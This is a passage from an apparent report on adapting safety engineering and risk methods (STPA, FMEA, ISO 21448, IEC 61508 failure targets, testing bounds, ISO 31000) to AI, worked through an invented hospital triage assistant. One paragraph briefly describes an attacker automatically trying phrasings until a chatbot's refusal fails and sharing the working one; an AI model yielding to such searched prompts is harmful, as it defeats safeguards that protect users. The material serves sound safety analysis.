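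Finally, the analyst writes scenarios that explain why an unsafe action might happen. In one scenario, the woman calls her weak arm "heavy", as speakers of her language do, and the translation program renders the word correctly. But the assistant was trained on records in which stroke patients mostly spoke of "weak" or "numb" arms, so it ranks her as routine. It still meets its contract, which limits only the overall miss rate. The hospital's written procedure lets nurses override a ranking only if the patient's pulse or blood pressure is abnormal, and hers are normal. The nurse follows the procedure, so the woman stays in the wrong queue even though every part of the system has worked as specified.

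The analyst must also consider safe actions that have no effect. Suppose the nurse does put the woman in the urgent queue. A colleague calls her name in the majority language, mispronounces it, gets no answer and moves on to the next patient.

An analyst using FMEA could have thought of either scenario. But the table gave the nurse's review a detection score of 6, as if it were an independent check, even though the hospital's procedure prevents the nurse from acting on a suspicion. Someone working down the table would repair the translation program and leave the procedure unchanged. STPA leads the hospital to rewrite the procedure, mark rankings that depend on translated text, and send later diagnoses back to the nurses.

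STPA's corresponding weakness is that it produces no probabilities. Leveson and Thomas describe it as a worst-case method and do not want analysts to argue over which scenario is most likely. The hospital would therefore have to check the records of its 28 missed minority-language patients to find out whether the word "heavy" explained 20 of the misses or just one.

Most analysts who apply STPA to AI also leave out the training data. Qi, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems*, surveyed 31 papers on systems that use machine learning. In 29 of them, the researchers modelled only the system in operation. Qi and colleagues propose extending the control structure to the people who collect data and train the model. At the hospital, the control structure would then include the vendor, and the analyst could ask whether anyone at the vendor had counted the minority-language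 patients in the training records.

Accounts of STPA's cost differ. Leveson, who developed the method, writes that in every comparison it found all the causes that older methods found and many more, with much less time and money. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026), however, describes cost as the main limit on STPA's use, and explores using language models to do some of the work. This creates new hazards, such as a tool that emails a report before errors in it are resolved. Writing scenarios seems particularly difficult. Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, sets out a more formal procedure for newcomers who get stuck and for reviewers who want to check whether a set of scenarios is complete.

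### Hazards in a system that works as intended

Carmakers had the same problem with driver assistance. Their main standard for electronic safety, ISO 26262, covers malfunctions, but a working camera may still fail to detect a pedestrian against a low sun. ISO 21448, published in 2022, addresses such failures in road vehicles. It defines "safety of the intended functionality" as the absence of unreasonable risk from two sources. The first is a function that is inadequate for its conditions because its specification was incomplete or its performance is limited. The second is misuse that the maker could reasonably foresee, such as a driver reading a book while the car steers.

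Engineers who follow ISO 21448 look for triggering conditions, like the low sun, that turn a limitation into a hazard. They sort driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether anyone knows about them. They redesign the system to handle known hazardous scenarios, and use tests and road trials to find unknown ones.

A hospital doesn't have to follow ISO 21448, which is a standard for cars, but the approach carries over well. A patient's description of a weak arm as "heavy" is a triggering condition. Until the hospital broke down its miss rate by language, such patients were part of an unknown hazardous scenario. Accepting every ranking on a busy night is a foreseeable misuse, and under the standard's approach the vendor would have to plan for it instead of blaming the nurse.

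The approach does not estimate how many unknown scenarios remain. Testing can reduce the number, but new ones will keep arising because people speak and fall ill in unexpected ways.

### Which control to choose first

Safety engineers also have a settled order of preference for ways to reduce a risk. Under Guide 51, designers should first make the product inherently safer, then add guards and other protective measures, and only then rely on information for users. The Department of Defense divides the same sequence into five steps: eliminate the hazard by choosing a different design, change the design to reduce the risk, add safety devices, add warning devices, and finally use signs, procedures, training and protective equipment.

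Controls near the bottom of the order are there because they work only if somebody notices, remembers and acts. Under the defence standard, training and warnings cannot move a hazard into the "eliminated" row of the matrix. For catastrophic and critical hazards, engineers should avoid relying on signs, procedures, training and protective equipment alone.

The hospital has an option at each of Guide 51's levels. The safer design is to leave minority-language patients to the nurses, which would cut total misses from 100 a year to 84. A protective measure might be an automatic alert that sends a senior nurse to anyone whose symptoms came through the translation program. If the alert caught half of the 28 minority-language misses, the total would be 86. The hospital could also tell the nurses that the assistant is less accurate for these patients. If this warning led them to catch one in seven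 of the 28, the total would be 96.

On these invented figures, the alert is almost as good as the redesign. But the alert's benefit depends on a senior nurse being free at two in the morning, and if none is, the total goes back towards 100. The redesign doesn't depend on this, but it does rely on the nurses remaining as good at triage as they were before the assistant arrived. Telling the nurses is the cheapest option and the one a busy hospital is most likely to choose. Because a missed stroke is catastrophic, telling them would be inadequate on its own under the defence standard.

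### Whether the tradition covers only physical injury

Critics can fairly call the official definitions narrow. Like Guide 51, the defence standard does not cover the applicants whom the bank refused, so an engineer could analyse the lending software for hazards without making a mistake and still report none.

Leveson and Thomas's method has no fixed list of losses. A loss can involve anything stakeholders value and are unwilling to lose, and their examples include sensitive information, reputation and customer satisfaction as well as life. The remaining steps are the same whether the loss is a death or a breach of privacy. Roel Dobbe applied Leveson's lessons to AI in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), arguing that nobody can make an AI system safe through model design alone, and that the analysis must include the people affected and the institutions around the system. The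 bank's customers could therefore name "creditworthy applicants cannot borrow" as a loss, and an engineer could trace it back through the lending software using the same steps.

This answer is right about what the method allows, but a survey by Qi and colleagues shows little sign that engineers were using the freedom that Leveson and Thomas give them. Of the 31 papers surveyed, 23 were about safety alone. Five also covered security, two privacy and one reliability, and none listed discrimination as a concern. This is partly because Qi and colleagues searched for work on robots and autonomous systems, and so found many papers about cars and ships.

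Rismani and colleagues tested whether people who work on the social harms of AI would want these methods. Between June and August 2022 they interviewed 30 practitioners at six companies: 11 researchers, 9 analysts or advisers, 8 managers and 2 engineers. Most interviews lasted about an hour. The interviewer spent about five minutes explaining each method, with a car tyre as the example for FMEA and a new surgical technique for STPA, and then ten minutes discussing it. The interviewer alternated which method came first to avoid favouring either.

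The practitioners' existing work was disorganised. They had no shared definition of social and ethical risk, and one product manager remarked that sociologists think in terms of harm while engineers think in terms of failure. They strongly agreed that both methods would give their work a useful structure. Many liked that STPA begins with stakeholders and losses, whereas FMEA gave them no systematic way to consider how people interact with a system. Their doubts were mostly about their employers. One product manager thought companies would need "to hire an entirely new type of person", and others wanted evidence that STPA worked before investing in it. The practitioners also wondered how either method could handle a model with no defined application.

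These are first impressions from people with no background in safety engineering, most of them at large multinational companies, and five minutes with a car tyre example is too little to judge FMEA on. The interviews do show that the practitioners did not regard the methods as irrelevant to social harm. Martelaro and colleagues, in an earlier study with eight participants, were more pessimistic and concluded that existing hazard analysis tools could not readily support machine learning.

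Rismani and others later applied both methods to text-to-image systems in *Beyond the ML Model* (2023), drawing on published research, interviews with developers and evaluators, and workshops with artists. Their sample FMEA covers processing data and integrating the model into a product. In the entry for the filter on users' prompts, the effect is that inappropriate language gets through, which scores 6, and the cause is that nobody keeps the filter up to date. In the STPA, one unsafe action is a product team's failure to set the model's parameters for a particular application, which leads to poor images that do not match the prompt.

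Both entries concern the work people do around the model, which is where an analyst can most easily act. The losses are very different, though, because offensive content is a social harm and a poor image mainly disappoints the customer. STPA can be used with either kind of loss, so the range of harms it uncovers depends heavily on the losses someone chose at the start.

Some harms remain difficult even with an open list. Suppose the hospital's nurses slowly lose the ability to sort patients without the assistant. An analyst can call this a hazard, but a hazard in STPA is a state that the system either is or isn't in, and skill can decline for years with no clear point at which the system enters that state. Homogenization, where every hospital in the region buys the same assistant, is also difficult. Leveson and Thomas advise analysts to draw the system's boundary around the parts that its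 designers can control, and no single hospital controls what the others buy. They do count regulation and insurance as forms of control, so a regional health authority could carry out the analysis with itself at the top of the diagram, but someone would first have to give it that job.

Contested harms are harder still. If the assistant prioritised patients with more years left to live, some people would regard the longer wait for older patients as a loss, while others would regard the years saved as the purpose. Leveson and Thomas include any loss that a stakeholder finds unacceptable, so both sides could add to the list, and the engineer would end up with contradictory constraints. Rismani and colleagues give the example of software that classifies people by gender. They argue that FMEA or STPA might make it marginally safer, but that neither can settle whether anyone should automate the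 task at all.

Leveson and Thomas write that management, government regulations or customers may define the losses. The vendor's customer is the hospital, so this list leaves out the woman with the stroke. The hospital could invite minority-language patients to the first step of the analysis, when the losses are defined. A product manager in the interviews said companies seldom do this because the people with the relevant knowledge are usually outside the team, and it takes time and money to find them, bring them in and explain the system to them.

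## Failure rates and reliability targets for AI systems

The hospital can use STPA to learn how a patient with a stroke could end up in the ordinary queue, but not how often this will happen. FMEA gives only scores from 1 to 10. Engineers who build nuclear plants and aircraft need probabilities, because they must convince a regulator that a disaster will be rare enough. Their methods work well for valves and relays, less well for ordinary software and worst for machine learning.

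### Scenarios, likelihoods and consequences

Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, reduced risk analysis to three questions: what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. The answers for each scenario form a triplet, and the risk is the whole set of triplets:

R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, i = 1, 2, …, N,

where sᵢ is a scenario, pᵢ its probability and xᵢ the damage it would do.

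The hospital already expects ten deaths a year from ordinary misses. Suppose its managers also worry about three rarer scenarios, with these invented probabilities.

| Scenario | Probability in a year | Extra deaths | Probability of at least this many extra deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| The translation program is down for a weekend | 0.2 | 1 | 0.221 |
| A faulty update sends every time-critical patient to the ordinary queue for a week | 0.02 | 4 | 0.021 |
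| The same fault lasts a month | 0.001 | 17 | 0.001 |

The last column gives the running total of the probabilities, starting from the bottom row and working up. Plotting these totals against the number of deaths produces what Kaplan and Garrick call a risk curve. They treat the curve itself as the risk, and because the analyst is also unsure where the curve lies, they recommend drawing a family of curves.

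Kaplan and Garrick preferred to say that risk is "probability and consequence". Many people would instead multiply each probability by its consequence and add the results, which gives 0.2 + 0.08 + 0.017, or about 0.3 extra deaths a year. Kaplan and Garrick thought this misleading. A hospital that loses one patient about every three years has roughly the same average as one that loses 300 patients in a single disaster every thousand years, but few managers would treat the two alike. NIST's "composite measure" and Guide 51's "combination" could be read either way.

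Kaplan and Garrick also separated two ideas that are both called probability. A frequency is the result of repeated trials, such as the 100 misses the hospital counted among 2,000 patients. A probability, in their usage, expresses how confident someone is, given what they know. The 0.001 figure for the month-long fault has to be a probability in this sense because no such month has occurred. Two people with different information can reasonably disagree about it. Kaplan and Garrick mention a man in Los Angeles who saw no risk in reaching into his mailbox because he did not know somebody had put a rattlesnake in it.

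Critics of a well-known US study of reactor accidents objected that no list of scenarios is complete. Kaplan and Garrick conceded this and suggested adding a category called "other" and estimating its probability the same way as for the listed scenarios. One piece of evidence is always that nothing in this category has happened yet, and its strength depends on how long people have been watching.

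### Targets in industry and aviation

IEC 61508 is the general standard for electrical and electronic systems that perform safety functions, such as closing a valve when the pressure in a tank gets too high. Engineers analyse the hazards to work out how much the function must reduce the risk, then assign the function one of four safety integrity levels (SILs). The standard sets target failure measures for each level, on a scale that depends on how often the function has to act.

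| Level | Probability of failing when needed, for a function needed at most once a year | Dangerous failures per hour, for a function needed more often or continuously |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1% to 10% | 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 |
| SIL 2 | 0.1% to 1% | 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million |
| SIL 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% | 1 in a billion to 1 in 100 million |

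Each band includes its lower limit but not its upper one.

Aviation has a stricter target for the worst failures. Under European rules for large aircraft, a catastrophic failure condition must be "extremely improbable". The training firm Sassofia (2024) gives the corresponding limit as an average probability of one in a billion per flight hour. The International Federation of Airworthiness traces this limit to a general objective of less than one accident per 10 million hours from all of an aircraft's systems combined. If a typical large aircraft has 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident, each one's share is one in a billion per hour.

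*Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) describes the target as reasonable. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of having the failure at least once in 30 years, and every aircraft has many critical systems. The paper also notes that the target excluded software faults.

The triage assistant misses 5% of time-critical patients and the nurses miss 6%. Both rates would fall in the SIL 1 band for functions that act rarely. Among minority-language patients, the assistant misses 14% of time-critical cases, which is outside every band.

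This comparison is only an illustration, because the assistant handles a time-critical patient every four or five hours, far more often than once a year. On the hourly scale, its 100 misses a year come to about 0.011 an hour, more than a thousand times the upper limit for SIL 1, so an engineer would not give it a SIL. It may still be worth buying, because, as Littlewood and Strigini pointed out, even a moderately dependable machine may reduce the risk in work where people often fail, such as surgery.

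### How much testing a target takes

Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial and the trials are independent. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean record, a statistician can look for the p at which such a record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p.

After n trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure probability p is about 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this rule to surgeons for any n above 30. A surgeon who has performed 100 operations without a certain complication can claim with 95% confidence only that its rate is below 3%.

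The same reasoning works for failures per hour. If a system fails at a constant rate λ, the chance that it runs for t hours without failing is e^(−λt), which falls to 5% when t is about 3/λ. The next table applies both versions to the upper limit of each band.

| Target | Trials needed without a failure | Hours needed without a failure | Time on one machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 30 | 300,000 | 34 years |
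| SIL 2 | 300 | 3 million | 340 years |
| SIL 3 | 3,000 | 30 million | 3,400 years |
| SIL 4 | 30,000 | 300 million | 34,000 years |
| One in a billion per hour | – | 3 billion | 340,000 years |

If the hospital aimed to show that the assistant misses fewer than 1% of minority-language patients, a modest target, it would need about 300 correct detections in a row. With 200 such patients a year, that would take 18 months, compared with two months for the majority. A single miss would raise the number of patients needed to about 475.

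A good system could easily fail this test. If the assistant's true miss rate were 0.5%, half the limit, it would have a 22% chance of getting 300 patients right in a row. The hospital could make the test fairer by accepting a few misses among many more patients, but it would have to wait years for the result.

Testing the assistant on old records would be faster, because it could rank 300 past patients in minutes, but the right records are hard to find. Someone has to establish the correct answer for each patient, and a stroke that nobody recognised may not be recorded as one. If the sample leaves out the patients whom nurses also find hard to assess, the assistant will look better than it is. The hospital could also pool its cases with nine similar hospitals and finish in about eight weeks, provided their patients describe symptoms in the same way.

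The rule also gives an upper bound for Kaplan and Garrick's "other" category, which here means accidents of a kind missing from the hospital's list. If the hospital has used the assistant for five years without such an accident, the 95% upper bound on their rate is 3/5, or 0.6 a year, so the record is still compatible with an average of one every 20 months.

### Shortcuts to a very low failure rate

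Nobody can test one computer for 340,000 years, so engineers have looked for other ways to support claims of extreme reliability. In 1993, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli examined the main ones for software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Their example was a system that must have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Testing one copy until it failed would take over a million years on average, and testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years.

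One shortcut is to correct each fault as it appears and extrapolate from the improvement. In an earlier experiment, a program's failure rate fell from 98% of inputs after programmers had removed one bug to 0.08% after six. If that trend continued, they would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last would take about 340,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini found similarly poor returns from testing in data from a military-style command and control system. Between the 40th and 130th failures, total testing time rose almost twelvefold, while the average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. This is because faults that cause frequent failures show up first. Once programmers have removed these, the remaining faults take longer to find and each correction improves reliability less. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about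 once in 5,000 years of running.

Engineers can also run three versions of a program, written by separate teams, and use the majority output. If each version fails on one input in a million and the failures are independent, two versions fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But programmers tend to make mistakes in the same difficult places. John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found that the versions failed together much more often than independence would predict. Butler and Finelli add that testing cannot establish independence at the reliability levels that matter, because joint failures would be too rare to observe.

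The hospital would have the same problem if it bought a second assistant from another vendor and treated a patient as urgent whenever either program did. If each missed 14% of minority-language patients independently, both would miss only 2%, or four patients a year. But if the word "heavy" accounted for 20 of the first assistant's 28 misses and the second assistant misread it too, together they would miss at least 20 patients a year, or 10%.

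A vendor might argue instead from its good record. Littlewood and Strigini calculate how much confidence such a record justifies for someone with no prior opinion. After n successes in n projects, the probability that the next one succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Nine successes would justify 91% confidence in the tenth product, which is far from the near-certainty that the strictest targets require. They also calculate that someone with no prior opinion who tests a program for 1,000 hours without a failure should give it an even chance of running for another 1,000 without failing.

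Later research has not removed the gap. Bishop, in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, also finds that the failure-rate limits testing can demonstrate are too high for avionics. In a 2025 talk, *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, Strigini observed that expensive analyses in support of very low accident probabilities often turn out to be wrong. Even a small chance of error can outweigh the calculated figure. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that an analysis is mistaken and that the true failure rate is 1 in 100,000 per hour, this possibility alone contributes 1 in 100 million per hour, ten times the aviation target.

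### Random and systematic failures

A valve that sticks because its seal has worn out is a random failure. A mechanic can fix it by fitting a new seal, and records of thousands of similar seals show how often to expect it. The assistant's error with the word "heavy" is a systematic failure, so the woman with the stroke would get the same wrong ranking even if the hospital moved the program to a new server. The vendor can remove the error only by changing the design or the process that produced it.

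A draft of IEC 61508 (IEC, 1997) gives an example of how maintenance staff might deal with random hardware failures and systematic failures. They record random hardware failures, compare how often these occur with the rate analysts predicted, and request a change if the rate is too high. They request a change for any systematic failure, whatever its rate.

Khlaaf objects to using FMEA for AI because of this distinction. Engineers can calculate the reliability of a circuit from the known failure rates of its parts. They have no such rates for software, and counting its failures does not reveal the design flaw that caused them.

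It may seem to follow that a failure probability for software is meaningless. Butler and Finelli come close to saying so, since a program is either correct or incorrect with respect to its specification and stays that way. But its inputs arrive unpredictably, and so its errors do too. If a program receives K inputs an hour and fails on each with probability p, the probability that it fails at least once in t hours is

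P = 1 − (1 − p)^(Kt).

The p in this formula depends on both the program and the setting where it is used. The assistant's miss rate is 5% at this hospital and would be 6% with the same software at a hospital with twice the share of minority-language patients. Littlewood and Strigini make the same point about operating systems, whose reliability varies greatly between sites.

Khlaaf is therefore right that a failure count is a poor guide to causes, and Butler and Finelli are right that nobody can test software for long enough to demonstrate a failure rate as low as one in a billion per hour. But a less demanding failure rate for a particular use can be measured and is useful. The hospital would not have known to look for a design flaw without the 14% figure.

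For ordinary software, safety engineers largely avoid the problem of measuring failure rates by controlling how people write the software. A higher safety integrity level (SIL) requires programmers to use more rigorous methods, such as formal verification, which mathematically proves that a program meets its specification. A software SIL therefore partly reflects how carefully the programmers worked.

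Khlaaf explains that this approach does not transfer easily to machine learning because it assumes that a program's design determines what it does. The design of a learned model determines only how the model learns. The vendor could prove that its training code contains no errors without knowing how the assistant will interpret "heavy". Careful programming remains useful for the software around a model, and Khlaaf cites a case in which an invalid number in the code caused uncontrolled acceleration. But much of what the assistant does comes from its training records, so the vendor would have to check with similar rigour where those records came from and whom they represent.

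Engineers can build a bridge to carry several times its expected load and infer that it will carry ordinary traffic. Littlewood and Strigini note that this inference rarely works for software, because a tiny change in the input can produce a completely different output. Replacing "weak" with "heavy" does not increase the load on the assistant in any sense an engineer could measure.

### Assumptions that AI breaks

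The rule of 3/n assumes that the failure probability stays the same during and after the test. But a hospital's patients change with the seasons and with migration, and the vendor may retrain the assistant. Under IEC's draft, engineers must return to an earlier stage of the safety work after any modification that affects safety, and should not assume that the old test procedures are still valid. If the vendor released a new version every three months, the hospital would see only 50 time-critical minority-language patients between releases. Even if the assistant got all of them right, the upper bound on its failure probability would be about 6%, so the hospital could never demonstrate a rate of 1% from its own cases with the current version.

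The trials must also be independent. Suppose the vendor reports 300 correct detections, but they come from 30 patients who each recorded their symptoms ten times. If the assistant is correct on one of a patient's recordings, it will probably be correct on the other nine, so the results provide little more evidence than 30 independent trials would. The upper bound is then close to 10%, not 1%. The same problem arises less obviously when most test patients come from one town or speak one dialect.

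Finally, the calculation assumes that nobody is trying to make the system fail. A chatbot might refuse a dangerous request in all but one of a million phrasings. Someone who chose phrasings at random would hardly ever succeed, but an attacker can run a program that tries one after another, then publish the one that works for others to copy. Khlaaf distinguishes between safety, which protects the surroundings from the system, and security, which protects the system from its surroundings, and notes that a safety assessment can treat an attack as one kind of hazard. A failure rate measured on ordinary users does not indicate how often attacks will lead to harm.

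Khlaaf would address some of these problems by specifying the conditions in which a system should work, which makers of self-driving cars call its operational design domain. A car that is safe on a motorway in clear weather may not be safe in a city or in snow. For the assistant, the domain might cover adults who speak the majority language or have a human interpreter. The hospital could then test the assistant on such patients and send everyone else directly to a nurse.

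A narrower domain makes the inputs more stable and the test more representative, although it doesn't stop an attacker. Narrowing the domain also depends on someone knowing which conditions matter. Until it investigated its misses, the hospital would not have thought to exclude patients who call a weak arm "heavy". This approach helps least with general-purpose models, for which developers define no such domain. Ziosi and colleagues warn that numerical scores for these models' risks can create a false sense of precision.

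### How the choice of event changes the number

To estimate a probability, one must first define the event. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) illustrates this with a forecast of a 40% chance of rain. The forecast could mean that it rains at some point on 40% of similar days, or that it will rain for about 40% of today, in which case rain today is almost certain. An AI system's risk is just as ambiguous, because the chance of harm is usually low for a single interaction, but the chance of at least one harmful interaction in a year may be high.

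The difference can be enormous. If a chatbot causes serious harm in one conversation in a million, most users would consider it very safe. Over ten million independent conversations, the probability of at least one serious harm is

1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^10,000,000 ≈ 1 − e^(−10) ≈ 99.995%,

and the expected number of harms is ten.

The hospital's own figures allow similar choices.

| Event | Calculation | Probability |
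|---|---|---|
| The assistant misses a time-critical condition in an arriving patient | 100/100,000 | 0.1% |
| The assistant misses a time-critical patient | 100/2,000 | 5% |
| The assistant misses a time-critical minority-language patient | 28/200 | 14% |
| An arriving patient dies because of a miss | 10/100,000 | 0.01% |
| At least one patient dies because of a miss during the year | 1 − e^(−10) | 99.995% |

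All five rows describe the same software in the same year. A vendor who counted every arriving patient as a demand on the system could report a failure rate of 0.1%, which would move the assistant from the SIL 1 band to SIL 2 without saving anyone. Most of those patients had no time-critical condition for the assistant to miss. The second and third rows are much more informative for judging whether it detects strokes. The last row would matter more to a health authority estimating how many deaths to expect and deciding whether to set up a system for reporting them.

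Gasiola and colleagues use the term "risk hacking" for choosing whichever interpretation gives the most convenient answer. They are particularly concerned about the AI Act because it leaves many assessments to the companies that provide or use AI systems. A company can gain from collecting less data, because if it estimates risk only from observed frequencies and has never observed a harm, its estimate is zero. The rule of 3/n removes part of this advantage, since observing no harm in 30 patients still gives an upper bound of 10% on the rate of harm.

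They suggest requiring estimates under several interpretations. This would make the hospital's report longer, but it would ensure that the 0.1% appears alongside the 14%. It would not settle which figure should determine whether the hospital may use the assistant, which is a question about acceptable risk.

### What standards require for AI

Standards bodies have mostly responded with guidance on design, data and evidence. In January 2024, ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on functional safety and AI. It divides AI technology into three classes. Existing safety standards are sufficient for the first class, the second needs additional methods, and no suitable methods are yet available for the third. The report also distinguishes AI that performs a safety function from AI that can only affect one indirectly. It contains no binding requirements, and the two organisations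 began work on a series of technical specifications, ISO/IEC TS 22440, to supply them.

Carmakers have a separate document, ISO/PAS 8800, which ISO published in December 2024. It is a publicly available specification (PAS), a format ISO uses for material that is not yet ready to become a full standard. It supplements the industry's existing standards for malfunctions and for hazards that arise without a malfunction. It covers the whole life of an AI component, including the choice of training data and the argument that the finished component is safe enough.

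Aviation provides a precedent for managing without a failure probability. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) normally expects manufacturers to relate the probability of a failure to its severity. But according to the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), evacuations vary too much for anyone to determine the probabilities of failures in equipment such as emergency lighting. The agency therefore excludes this equipment from the general rule and instead requires particular design features or specific demonstrations of reliability.

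Aircraft designers also follow a fail-safe principle. They assume that any single component may fail during a flight, however unlikely that is. A hospital could likewise assume that the assistant will miss patients. For example, a nurse who had not seen the ranking could reassess everyone in the ordinary queue after 20 minutes. If the nurse caught nine in ten of the minority-language patients the assistant had missed, the number still waiting would fall from 28 a year to about three. The hospital could check that result within a few years without knowing why the assistant had made each mistake.

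NIST's plans for critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems, are closer to this approach than to numerical targets. *Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure Profile*, a concept note from April 2026 (Sheh and Stanley, 2026), lists deterministic behaviour and fail-safe operation among the stringent requirements that the future document will address. Sheh and Stanley also call for rigorous testing, and their examples include plant monitoring systems whose operators watch for conditions outside the range in which the AI has been shown to work.

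The note does not mention SILs or a target failure rate, and it names no method of hazard analysis. An operator could use it to ask a vendor for fail-safe controls, but not to decide whether one failure in 1,000 demands is good enough. Sheh and Stanley ask readers to suggest other standards the profile should align with, so NIST could still align it with IEC 61508.

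## Risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives

ISO 31000 defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, so a manager who follows it has to start with the hospital's objectives. A safety engineer can estimate how often the triage assistant will miss a stroke without knowing them. Under the ISO definition, the same ten deaths a year can be a large risk, a small one or arguably no risk at all, depending on which objectives the hospital has chosen.

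### Effect, uncertainty and objectives

The hospital's compensation bill can deviate from the expected in either direction. Suppose that 5% of the deaths from missed cases lead to a $2 million payment to the patient's family. With ten such deaths a year, the hospital should expect to pay

10 × 5% × $2 million = $1 million.

The hospital will never pay exactly the expected $1 million in a year, because each payment is $2 million. If the deaths and claims are independent, there is about a 61% chance of no payments in a year, a 30% chance of one, and a 9% chance of two or more. In a year with no payments, the hospital is $1 million better off than it expected. This is a positive effect of uncertainty on its budget, even though about ten patients have died.

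ISO treats uncertainty as a lack of information, so its definition of risk does not clearly cover harm that everyone can foresee. When police use accurate face recognition to identify everyone at a lawful demonstration, for example, the loss of anonymity is close to certain. ISO accepts that an event's consequences may be certain, but a manager could reasonably treat this loss as a known drawback of the plan and leave it out of the risk assessment.

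Objectives can be almost anything. InterPARES Trust, a research project on digital records, reproduces a note from ISO's 2009 vocabulary that gives financial, health and safety, and environmental goals as examples. An objective can apply to a whole organisation or to a single project, product or process. The hospital might want to stay within its budget, while its emergency department wants every stroke patient to see a doctor within 20 minutes.

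It is less clear what an effect should deviate from. ISO 31000 refers to the expected, but ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2024), the European adoption of the AI risk guidance ISO/IEC 23894, includes a note that describes risk under ISO 31000 as a deviation from the objectives. The two readings give different results. If the hospital expects ten deaths and ten patients die, there is no deviation from the expected. If its objective was to have fewer than the twelve deaths it had with nurses alone, it has done better by two. If its objective was to keep deaths in every language group at or below the nurses' rate of 6 per 1,000 time-critical patients, it has failed, because the rate among minority-language patients is 14.

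### The dispute over the definition

Risk specialists criticised the definition soon after ISO published it. Matthew Leitch (2010) argued in *The New International Standard on Risk Management* that the standard was unclear, that organisations could not comply with it and would make illogical decisions if they tried, and that it had little to offer on probability, data or models. Aven (2011) concluded in *On the new ISO guide on risk management terminology* that many definitions in the vocabulary behind the standard, above all that of risk, were not consistent or meaningful.

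Terje Aven, a Norwegian risk scientist, prefers to define risk as the consequences of an activity for something that people value, together with the uncertainty about those consequences. Wilson and colleagues used a similar definition when they examined fairness tests for hiring software. The main practical difference from the objectives-based definition is that a risk can exist before anyone sets an objective, since a patient's life, for example, has value even if the hospital has no target for strokes.

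The best-known defence came from Grant Purdy, one of the standard's principal authors. In *ISO 31000:2009*, Purdy (2010) presented it as a simple way of thinking about risk that could begin to resolve the inconsistencies between fields. He acknowledged that this would be hard on specialists with their own terms, but thought standardisation inevitably involved compromise.

The two sides continued the argument in a trade magazine in 2012. According to the risk writer John Adams, Purdy's reply included the point that standards may not reflect the best available practice. In *Is ISO 31000 fit for purpose?*, Adams (2012) complained that most of the reply explained and excused the standard's imperfections. Adams was Purdy's opponent in the exchange, so his account is hardly neutral.

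Purdy and the critics were partly answering different questions. A hospital's finance director, fire officer and head of computing need a common way to report their worries, and a loose definition may be the only kind all three will accept. But the critics are right about the wording. The hospital can avoid the problem by writing down which baseline it uses, though nothing in the definition prompts it to. Aven repeated the criticism in *The flaws of the ISO 31000 conceptualisation of risk* (2017), but ISO kept the definition in its 2018 edition. According to ISO's schedule, the comment period on a committee draft of the next edition closed on 1 March 2026.

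### From criteria to review

ISO's process begins by defining the scope, context and criteria. The hospital might limit the scope to the assistant's use in the emergency department. The context includes the law, the contract with the vendor, patients' expectations and the hospital's culture. Risk criteria specify how much risk of each type the hospital may take in pursuit of its objectives. ISO says organisations should set these criteria at the start, taking account of their obligations and the views of stakeholders. Patients are stakeholders because the term includes anyone affected by a decision.

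Risk assessment then proceeds in three stages. Staff first identify what might help or hinder the objectives, including causes outside the hospital's control, such as a change in the local population. They next analyse the likelihood and consequences of each risk and how well the existing controls work. Finally, they evaluate the results by comparing them with the criteria. The hospital may then do nothing more, keep its existing controls, study the risk further, consider treatment, or reconsider its objectives.

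ISO lists seven options for treatment.

| Option | What the hospital could do |
|---|---|
| Avoid the risk by not starting or continuing an activity | Stop using the assistant |
| Take or increase the risk to pursue an opportunity | Install the assistant in a second emergency department |
| Remove the source of the risk | Replace the translation program with interpreters |
| Change the likelihood | Have the vendor retrain the assistant on more minority-language records |
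| Change the consequences | Reassess everyone in the ordinary queue after 20 minutes |
| Share the risk | Buy insurance, or make the vendor pay part of any claim |
| Retain the risk by informed decision | Record that the board knows about the 14% miss rate and accepts it |

ISO 31000 sets no order of preference among the options for treating a risk, whereas safety engineers put safer design before warnings. Under ISO 31000, the hospital weighs each option's benefits for its objectives against the cost, effort and disadvantages, so it could choose insurance without first trying to improve the assistant.

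Suppose an insurer offers to cover all the payments to families for $1.2 million a year. The hospital would pay $200,000 more than its average losses but would no longer face a 9% chance of having to pay $4 million or more in one year. This could be a good bargain for the finance director, but the number of deaths would stay at ten. If the premium did not depend on the miss rate, the hospital would also lose its financial reason to improve the assistant, because any reduction in payments would benefit the insurer. The insurer could restore the incentive by offering a discount to hospitals that test the assistant separately for each language group.

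The remaining steps are monitoring, review and record-keeping. ISO warns that treatments may fail or create new risks, and says decision-makers should know how much risk remains. The hospital should consult stakeholders throughout and repeat earlier steps when it learns something new.

### How risks reach the board

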